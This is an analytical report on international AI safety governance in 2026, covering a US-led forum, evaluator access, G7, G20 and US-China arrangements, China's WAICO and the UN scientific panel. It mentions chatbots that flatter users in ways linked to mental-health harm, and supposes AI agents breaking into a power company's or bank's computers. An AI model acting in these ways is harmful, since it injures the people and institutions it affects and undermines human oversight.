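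This design could protect secrets very well if it worked, but it makes errors harder to find. A tester who gets a surprising result normally looks at the model's answers to see what went wrong, and those answers may contain the secret. Someone also has to approve the software that does the checking, so each side has to trust its own experts to spot a trick. Developers would still have to prove that the model they submitted is the one they use.

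Companies have so far relied on simpler protections. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. People familiar with the talks said both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Some protection is reasonable, but the information a company most wants to hide can also show how dangerous a model is. A ban on working at two companies at once would also make it harder to compare the companies, which a forum would need to do to apply one standard to all.

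Inspectors could misuse their position too. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, especially if the device that checks a chip can also switch it off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. After the order of June 2026, a country that buys American chips would probably insist on that requirement.

### Who is bound when checking is weak

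A developer may follow a rule because it agrees with it or because it expects to be caught breaking it. If being caught skipping a safety test would cost a company three times what it gains by skipping, it has a commercial reason to run the test only when the chance of being caught is above one in three. The evaluators at OpenAI may well have that chance of catching violations within the subjects OpenAI has agreed to, but a violation elsewhere in the company would be much less likely to be discovered. Careless companies could then catch up with careful ones, and the forum would not prevent the race that Altman wants it to stop.

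Weak common checks would also affect governments unequally. The United States and China can use their large intelligence services to watch each other's developers. Kenya and Singapore would mostly have to rely on what the US government told them about both American and Chinese companies. If it accused a Chinese developer using secret evidence, the other members could not judge whether the accusation was true. Inspectors employed by the forum would make these members less dependent on the US government, but the inspectors would have to work mainly in the United States and China, and either country could refuse to admit them. In that case, the leading developers would follow the forum's rules only as far as they or their governments chose.

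## What has the United States accepted and refused?

International inspectors could check most frontier developers only with the US government's consent, and President Trump has said he does not want international control of AI. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for it, as Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports. Three days later the White House announced that it had agreed with China to discuss AI's risks and to set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents. American policy in 2026 included other refusals and agreements, which differ mainly in who the other parties were and how much the United States would have had to show them.

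### Trump's reasons

Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He expected AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and refused to stifle its growth. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports that he attributed warnings about AI to the "same group of people" who had promoted "the Russia hoax", and compared these warnings to those about climate change. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice instead of accepting international rules.

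The attack on the critics is weak because it concerns who gives the warnings, not whether the warnings are right. The critics also include the heads of the companies that build AI. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council the next day for global cooperation on safety standards.

The argument about the American lead is better, but it does not apply to every rule. A limit that slowed American and Chinese developers equally would leave the gap between them about the same. Such a limit would hurt the United States if China secretly broke it, and inspectors cannot yet reliably rule that out. The Department of Justice mostly investigates and prosecutes people after they have broken a law, so it can hardly replace testing a model before release.

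The United States had turned down weaker texts before. In February 2025, it and Britain refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which contained no very specific commitments. According to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*, Britain complained that the declaration was vague on global governance and national security, while the United States gave no clear reason. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that America wanted to work with the other countries and neither needed nor wanted to "go it alone". That November, the US delegation stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg and did not join its declaration, which covered AI. This was partly because of a quarrel with the South African hosts, but according to Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, it also reflected a preference for domestic industrial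 strategy and "selective bilateral partnerships". The events of 2026 mostly support that interpretation.

### The principles that Washington wrote

The United States used its 2026 G20 presidency to propose its own text, the Carolina Principles, which are non-binding guidelines for AI and other new technologies. The members endorsed them on 2 September at a meeting of ministers in North Carolina. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that, under the principles, governments should make rules sector by sector, work more closely with companies in vetting technology, consider the downsides of delaying a useful product, and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

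China and Russia supported them, and Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said that winning everyone over had taken enormous work. He was probably not counting South Africa, because the United States had announced that it would not invite the South African government to any G20 meetings during the US presidency of the group, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20*. The European Commission had reservations. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, warned of attacks by uncontrolled models and insisted on close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). There, Altman and Hassabis also raised the need for international standards and oversight.

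The advice against new regulators would not necessarily rule out Altman's forum. A body that only publishes standards and analysis is not a regulator, and China endorsed the principles in the same summer that it founded WAICO. But a forum that licensed models or inspected companies would clearly contradict a text that the United States had just persuaded its rivals to accept.

### France's proposal to the G7

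Trump joined the other G7 leaders in a statement on AI at Evian in June. They promised closer coordination on its risks and opportunities, and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* paraphrases President Emmanuel Macron of France as arguing that such access was in Washington's own interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. Amodei and Hassabis proposed their US-led coalition over lunch, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a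 US-led AI coalition*, noted the same day that no binding outcome had followed.

France, which held the G7 presidency, then proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, sought commitments to the group at ministerial meetings in September and October. She later told the French Senate that she had failed because the United States wanted to follow its own approach. The Americans would not join a common statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for the results of an American assessment. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) relays Politico Europe's report of her account.

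The second meeting, held online on 20 October, therefore ended with a summary by the French presidency. A host can publish such a summary without anyone else's approval, and it commits nobody. The French summary mentioned considering closer coordination on identifying risks, the sharing of incident data and a separate high-level group.

A White House official told Politico Europe anonymously that the French proposal was vaguely defined and that the administration feared unnecessary bureaucracy. He pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had set up to bring government and industry together, as the American approach. The complaint about vagueness may be fair, since it is unclear from the published accounts whose models the group would test or whether a company could refuse. But governments usually settle such questions by negotiating, and the other six were ready to continue.

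The United States already works with most of these countries in the network of AI safety institutes, where officials compare testing methods. In the French group, they would have tested particular models and shared what had gone wrong. Most of the secrets revealed would have been those of American companies, which build most frontier models. This would explain why Washington accepted the network and refused the group, although the White House official did not give it as a reason.

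France said it would return to the talks in December, the last month of its presidency. Until then, Le Hénanff planned to pursue the idea within Europe, with France's AI safety institute, INESIA, and its computer science institute, Inria. No outcome from the talks had been reported in the first days of December.

### The Paris call

On 9 November, twenty days after the G7 ministers' meeting, Macron gathered a different group of about fifty people, in Paris and by video. They included leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and executives from seven AI companies. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments, based on the French presidency's communiqué.

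Most of the commitments concern testing. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, building on the work of the network of institutes. The tests would cover loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. This would be an improvement, because CAISI has stopped publishing its findings and outsiders can rarely compare one institute's results with another's.

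The signatories also promised to improve early warning and reporting of serious incidents, and agreed to study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers accepted that they should disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts test their systems, and be able to interrupt their operation. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

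The French presidency specified no timetable or penalties, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews (2026). It called the text the first to unite companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Sixteen companies had already signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so the call is less new than it sounds. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, which suggests that even supporters did not expect common rules.

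The United States attended, but it is unclear whether it signed the communiqué. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined by video, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", in a post that NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces. Taken literally, that would include Bessent. But press accounts of the communiqué list him as a participant and do not name the United States as a signatory. His government had also just declined to join six allies in a statement on much the same subjects.

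The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign. They promised to admit independent experts, although their government had not publicly promised to allow it. That could matter, because *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had blocked British testers for a time.

### Britain's plan for 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, announced in September that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and seek a single set of global principles and standards. At the same time, he announced a partnership with the United States to protect Britain's critical infrastructure using AI, according to klaipeda.diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*.

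On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact and told a committee of MPs what it should contain. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Burnham also wants the public to be confident that AI will serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

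He based the warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. Its experts believed that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute was to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting.

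The leaders would not adopt the compact until their Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act, but he may not be able to go much faster. According to a Politico analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, he will probably avoid any substantive move in Miami and begin private talks instead, because the US administration resists international regulation. One person familiar with the British discussions compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing".

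A coalition without the United States and China could agree on how to test frontier models but would have few of its own to test, because those two countries hold most of the world's AI computing power. Its members could require models to pass the tests before they are sold in their markets, as aviation regulators do with aircraft, but Burnham has not proposed this.

Politico also notes that Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks, because American banks were at the centre of that crisis and the US government wanted help.

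### What Washington agreed with China

Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington two days after his UN speech. The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. The White House did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

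If an American AI agent broke into the computers of a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it faced an accident or an attack. A credible warning from Washington through an agreed channel could prevent a retaliation that neither side wanted. The channel would not require either country to admit inspectors or limit its developers. But without a definition of a reportable incident, each government would decide for itself when to call, and it would most want to keep embarrassing incidents quiet.

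Bessent described a somewhat wider purpose on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. His government was willing to discuss testing with its main rival three weeks after refusing a testing group with its allies because China and the United States would only compare methods, while France wanted to test the models themselves. China can also offer Washington information about accidents at Chinese frontier developers, whereas most of the G7 have no comparable developers to report on.

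Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology. Because the guardrails were left undefined, supporting them is compatible with that position and with almost any other.

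Bessent described a more specific result to CNBC. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule would cover a missile defence system that has to respond within seconds, while the second would let AI take smaller actions autonomously. Either would go further than President Biden's November 2024 understanding with Xi on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

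The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua, quoted by the Indian news site Rediff (2026), reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". In this account Xi makes an appeal and does not mention the armed forces. The difference does not show that Bessent was wrong, since governments often publish only the parts of a conversation they like. But other countries cannot rely on a military rule that only one of the two parties has described. The accounts also use different names for the technology. The White House said in September that both sides would call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua still wrote "AI" in November.

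### A declaration on supply chains

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, the American alliance for AI supply chains founded in December 2025. The European Union joined Pax Silica in June but did not sign the declaration.

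According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the signatories will cooperate against economic coercion and supply disruptions. They will also try to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could endanger national security, and will protect the ports, power supplies and networks on which the industry depends. As VOA describes it, the declaration is about protecting the technology from outsiders and does not cover how developers should test a model or when they should hold one back.

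The State Department did not name China as the target, but the Chinese foreign ministry replied as if it had. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. On 16 November, the day she spoke, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi met anyway, so the talks on safety have so far continued despite the competition over chips. It is less clear whether the talks can produce much while that competition lasts.

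### Which arrangements are working

Little of what Washington accepted was in operation at the beginning of December.

| Arrangement | Other parties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Eight countries and the European Union | Working, with joint guidance on testing methods |
| Carolina Principles (September) | The G20 | Ministers have endorsed them; leaders are due to adopt them in Miami |
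| AI dialogue (September) | China | Senior officials are in contact; no published results |
| Incident channel (September) | China | Agreed, but not operational in mid-November |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | China | Undefined |
| Human control of military decisions (November) | China | Bessent's account only |
| San Francisco Declaration (November) | Nine partners | Signed; the cooperation it promises is at an early stage |

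The most important gap is the incident channel. According to Reuters' sources, cited by VOA, the two governments were still communicating mainly through direct contact between senior officials. That can work when relations are good and the right official is available, but it is less dependable at night or during a dispute over Taiwan.

The Miami summit could change two of the entries. The G20 leaders were expected to adopt the Carolina Principles, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time that year. Adoption seems likely but not certain. The G20 foreign ministers failed to agree on any joint text in October, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an automatically written article, but they were divided mainly over wars, and the technology ministers had already agreed. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* predicted that the summit would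 concentrate on deregulation, energy and technological innovation, which leaves little room for a new safety body.

### What this means for a forum led by the United States

The United States has accepted cooperation most readily when it wrote the text, chose its partners or received something of similar value in return. It has avoided arrangements that would let other governments examine American models. OpenAI's plan of 21 September, which relies on CAISI and binds no government, suits these preferences fairly well. If the United States ever leads a forum, that forum will probably resemble OpenAI's plan more than the IAEA.

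Washington refused the French proposal, although it was hardly more demanding than OpenAI's. Both involved testing by national institutes and a common approach to incidents, and France is not reported to have asked for licences or penalties. The administration may have disliked France's leadership and the prospect of another committee, in which case it might accept nearly the same content from CAISI. Or it may not want to share test results and incident reports with allies at all, in which case an American chair would not win its support. Its request to wait for an American assessment is consistent with both explanations.

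General commitments are easy to make, so asking for them would not easily show allies which explanation is right. A better test would be to ask Washington for something specific, such as CAISI's results for the next frontier model or the incident reports that Washington intends to give Beijing. Britain is well placed to ask, since its institute has more money than CAISI and has experience with the work. If Washington refused even Britain, the other members of a US-led forum could expect it to share standards but not the evidence behind them.

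## What do China and the United Nations offer?

China and the United Nations offer a place to countries that a US-led forum might leave out. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, promises training, technology and common standards. The UN has a scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI and a meeting, the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss it. Neither China nor the UN has announced any power to test frontier models or stop a release, so these bodies compete with Altman's forum more on membership and access than on safety.

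### What WAICO's founders agreed

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. He warned an audience largely from developing countries of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, and representatives of the other founding countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to keep AI developing "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction".

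Görgen said the founders were China and 28 other countries, which was correct at the time. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists all 29, including China. The list also matches Reuters' count of ten African and twelve Asian signatories in The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, if China is one of the twelve. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members.

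China was the first founding member to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). When the article was published on 10 November, WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November but gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so it is unclear whether WAICO legally existed by then.

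The Chinese ministry's announcement did not cover how members vote, who pays or who will run the secretariat. Russia's foreign ministry has published the treaty text, but officials promoting WAICO have said little about these rules, which will determine how much influence its smaller members have. If each country had one vote, the African signatories, at least 13 of the 38, could form a strong group. Under consensus, China could block any decision, but so could small members such as Laos. If China paid most of the budget, it would have considerable influence under either rule, as the United States did at UNESCO until it stopped paying.

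### Access before safety

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems compatible and supporting open-source development. The RCC is an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, six of which were founding members of WAICO. Клерк.ру also lists joint research and education, and help with introducing AI in industry and medicine. Anadolu's *What to expect from China’s global AI conference* mentions a platform to match countries that need AI with suppliers, though it cites only a blog on the Chinese site Baidu.

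Safety is one of the official aims, but none of these tasks involves testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting accidents or checking what a developer does. President Xi Jinping did raise the subject in Shanghai the day after the signing, when he asked countries to be more alert to risks and to keep AI under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

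Specialists who met on 23 July noted that Chinese AI law refers to the same risk categories as the main international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk), but they disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers yet take catastrophic risks seriously. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. It also reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their model evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources at a UN technology summit in Geneva. China has so far pursued such work outside WAICO, though WAICO could take it on later.

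China's most specific promise in Shanghai was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, that would be fewer than eight places each a year. A small ministry could benefit from eight trained officials, but they would not give it its own data centre or AI model.

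### China's case against exclusive groups

Xi described WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South (the world's poorer countries), according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* translates him as saying that AI should be a "symphony" of international cooperation, not one country's solo venture. He also objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI or put their own security above everyone else's.

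In October the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun added that every country should have the basic capacity to develop AI independently, and that others should respect its digital sovereignty (reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026)). Amodei's coalition of democracies divides countries along ideological lines, which Mao Ning warned against in her November complaint about closed groupings, as reported by VOA.

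The case is partly self-serving. The United States cites national security to keep advanced chips from China, so China would be the first to gain if governments stopped using that justification. But other countries can benefit from the principle whatever China's motives are, and the order of June 2026 showed American allies that they too could lose access overnight.

The case is weaker as a guide to safety. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, wide access would endanger every country, including poor ones. The principle that AI should benefit all is not enough to determine who may use such a model. China would also need a rule for deciding when a security concern is genuine, and Xi's objection to overstretching the concept of security doesn't include one.

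China has kept its promise of open membership so far. It invited the European Commission to join in the autumn, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites the Brussels publication Rapporteur. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also asked the United States to join (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). Both invitations came after the founders had signed the agreement and chosen Shanghai as the seat, so newcomers would join on terms that others have written. Lehane's July plan for a global approach based on American law has the same defect.

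WAICO's relationship with the UN is also vague. When a reporter asked about it on 17 July, the foreign ministry's Lin Jian replied that China had always wanted AI governance to develop within the UN framework (董, 2026, *外交部：将推动世界人工智能合作组织尽早启动运转*). He described no formal link, and WAICO is legally separate from the UN.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023. His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy, but he also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and China is one of those countries by any measure of computing power or model quality.

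### Who stayed out and who might become dependent

The Business Times' *Waico* points out that no G7 or EU country was among the 29 founders. India, a member of Pax Silica, did not sign in July. African countries made up more than a third of the original signatories, so the critics quoted by Tanner and colleagues exaggerate when they say that few took part. They are more convincing when they call the launch more of an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments.

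A US-led forum is hardly an alternative for Cuba, Iran and Russia, because all three are under heavy US sanctions. Other members have not committed to one side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States helped to found.

Countries that rely on Chinese AI face a somewhat different risk from those that rely on American AI. A government that has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. Some of the specialists thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by publishing models than by making diplomatic promises. They also noticed Chinese companies becoming more selective, under commercial pressure, about what they publish and when. A country that had built its public services on Chinese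 models could keep the old version but might have to pay for the next one or do without it.

Standards could create a slower kind of dependence. If WAICO's technical standards followed what Chinese companies already do, a health ministry that adopted them would find Chinese software and equipment the easiest to connect, and officials trained in China would already know how to use these products. According to The Business Times, WAICO could shape how the world uses AI in ways like this without any formal authority over its members. The same worry applies to a forum run through CAISI, because one of CAISI's aims is to spread American AI.

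China's shortage of chips limits what it can offer. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei showed a system that links many of its chips to train large models. But the company produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia, and Chinese developers want most of it for themselves. A WAICO member that needs a large data centre may still have to rely on an American supplier.

### The UN's scientific panel

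The UN General Assembly (2025) set the terms of reference for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for applications, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Assembly decides by majority, so a single refusal could not stop the panel as it had stopped France's proposal to the G7.

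The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. In its summary, the UN (2026) promises an assessment without undue optimism or pessimism. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report covers seven areas, including the progress of AI research, human rights, the economy and child safety. It attributes about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15 per cent to China. These shares broadly match Epoch AI's estimates, which also include smaller installations. The panel also documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

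The report's most important argument is that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel finds that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lag behind. At that rate, the tasks would become about three to eight times as long from one annual report to the next. In the meantime, the panel plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different methods of governing AI work.

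The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel cannot tell governments what to do. The co-chairs have defended this limit, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. They are probably right, because a panel that told the United States or China to slow down would soon be arguing about its own membership. Its lack of access to companies is a bigger handicap, because the panel reviews existing research and cannot make a developer hand over a model or internal records. METR could draw on staff interviews and tests of unreleased models at Anthropic, but the panel has no right to either.

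### The Global Dialogue in Geneva and New York

The Global Dialogue is open to all 193 UN member states and to companies, researchers and civil society. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The session's four themes were AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it, safety, and human rights with human oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

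Some of the specialists saw Geneva as the Global South's first real opportunity to influence how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion abstract. Both views fit the mandate, since the Dialogue is for exchanging experience and views and cannot bind a government or a company. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, when the UN also reviews its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, the Global Digital Compact. The co-chairs are supposed to contribute to that review by seeking common understandings on priorities for AI governance. The Assembly has not yet authorised a third session.

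### What countries without frontier developers want

Before Geneva, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The result for governments includes those of rich countries, but it fits what countries without frontier developers have asked for elsewhere.

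Zambia has pursued the aim at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building. Zambia and China then started a group of supportive countries there to carry it out. Zambia later became a founding member of WAICO.

In Shanghai, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading institution for AI. Guests are expected to say such things, so Kazakhstan's membership of both WAICO and Pax Silica is better evidence of what it wants. It seems to want chips and models from whoever will supply them. The specialists reported that many other Pax Silica members were seeking reassurance about access to American frontier models after the June order.

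Brazil also signed in Shanghai. Görgen, who advises a Brazilian ministry but writes in a personal capacity, fears that countries like his will supply data, energy, minerals and customers while the owners of the infrastructure keep the gains. Training places and free models would not remove that concern. Addressing it would mean giving these countries a say in the terms of trade, and perhaps a share of the profits, which neither China nor the United States has offered.

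The UN panel similarly attributes the gap between countries to differences in their ability to influence how AI develops, not just to use it. This makes the choice between capacity and safety less stark than the ranking suggests. A government with no experts who can evaluate a model has to trust an American, British or Chinese assessment. Training such experts and giving them computers would build capacity and also let the government judge for itself whether a model was safe. Guterres asked in Geneva for guaranteed access for developing countries, which a forum could interpret to include access for their testers.

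### How they compare with a US-led forum

| Body | Members | Safety content | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories, open to others; no G7 or EU country in the July groups | Safe AI as an aim; no model tests or incident reports announced | No penalties announced |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | Reviews evidence on risks | None, and no policy recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | Safety is one of four themes | None |
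| OpenAI's US-led forum | CAISI and the institutes of ten named countries (September plan) | Standards for self-improving AI, human control and incidents | Loss of access, by implication (July); national adoption only (September) |

OpenAI's September plan has the most precise safety content. It covers the country where most frontier developers are, but leaves out China and most of the countries that would only use the technology. WAICO includes China and many of those countries, but China has not announced any duty for its developers under the agreement. The UN bodies include every country but have the least power.

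WAICO has a stronger legal form than OpenAI's September plan because it rests on a treaty. A small member could in principle use the treaty to hold China to a promise of access. Success would depend on how specific China's promises are, and the public ones are mostly general. The network of safety institutes has already produced joint guidance on testing, although it cannot bind anyone.

A country can belong to several of these bodies at once, as Kenya and Kazakhstan do, unless one of the leading states objects. Joining several would make sense for most countries without frontier developers. They could learn about testing from the institutes, take Chinese training and open models, and use the UN panel's reports to check what both sides tell them. But membership would not help them much after a serious accident. If an American or Chinese AI agent broke into a Kenyan bank, none of the rules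 announced so far would require the developer or its government to tell Kenya what had happened.

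## Would a forum restrain the leading states or strengthen them?

Altman says that no single country should dominate AI, and he wants the United States to lead the forum meant to prevent that. Political scientists have argued for decades over whether a powerful state that sets up an international body gives up some of its power or gains more. Their theories make different assumptions about what the powerful state wants and what alternatives weaker states have, and not all of those assumptions hold for AI.

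### Institutions that mirror power

Realists think international bodies mostly do what their strongest members want. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives this view from five assumptions:

- no authority stands above states
- every state has some military means of hurting others
- no state can be certain what the others intend
- states want above all to survive
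- they think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate

Mearsheimer concludes that states fear one another, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals. A government considering an agreement therefore asks whether its rival would gain more and whether it would cheat. He argues that the most powerful states design institutions to keep or increase their share of world power. In his view, NATO was basically an American tool for managing power, and it was the balance between the two superpowers that kept Europe stable.

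Concern about relative gains could lead a state to reject a useful AI rule. Suppose a common safety rule delayed American developers by six months and Chinese developers by three. Both countries might be safer, but the average American lead would shrink from seven months to four, so a realist would expect Washington to refuse. Amodei reasons similarly, as he wants to slow development without giving up the American lead.

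Realism allows for restraint between rivals. Mearsheimer points to the arms control agreements of the Cold War and says that rivals can strike deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and satisfy their concerns about cheating. A limit on frontier AI would have to meet the same two conditions, and inspectors cannot yet do much to ease concerns about cheating.

The theory that institutions matter little does not easily explain why powerful states put so much effort into them. Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more hopeful theory. That hardly describes the Trump administration, which still worked hard to get the G20 to endorse its Carolina Principles. Ruggie, another political scientist, replied that American officials after the Second World War had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and pursued them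 despite opposition from realists. His history shows that the officials valued institutions, but it does not show that institutions later changed what the United States did.

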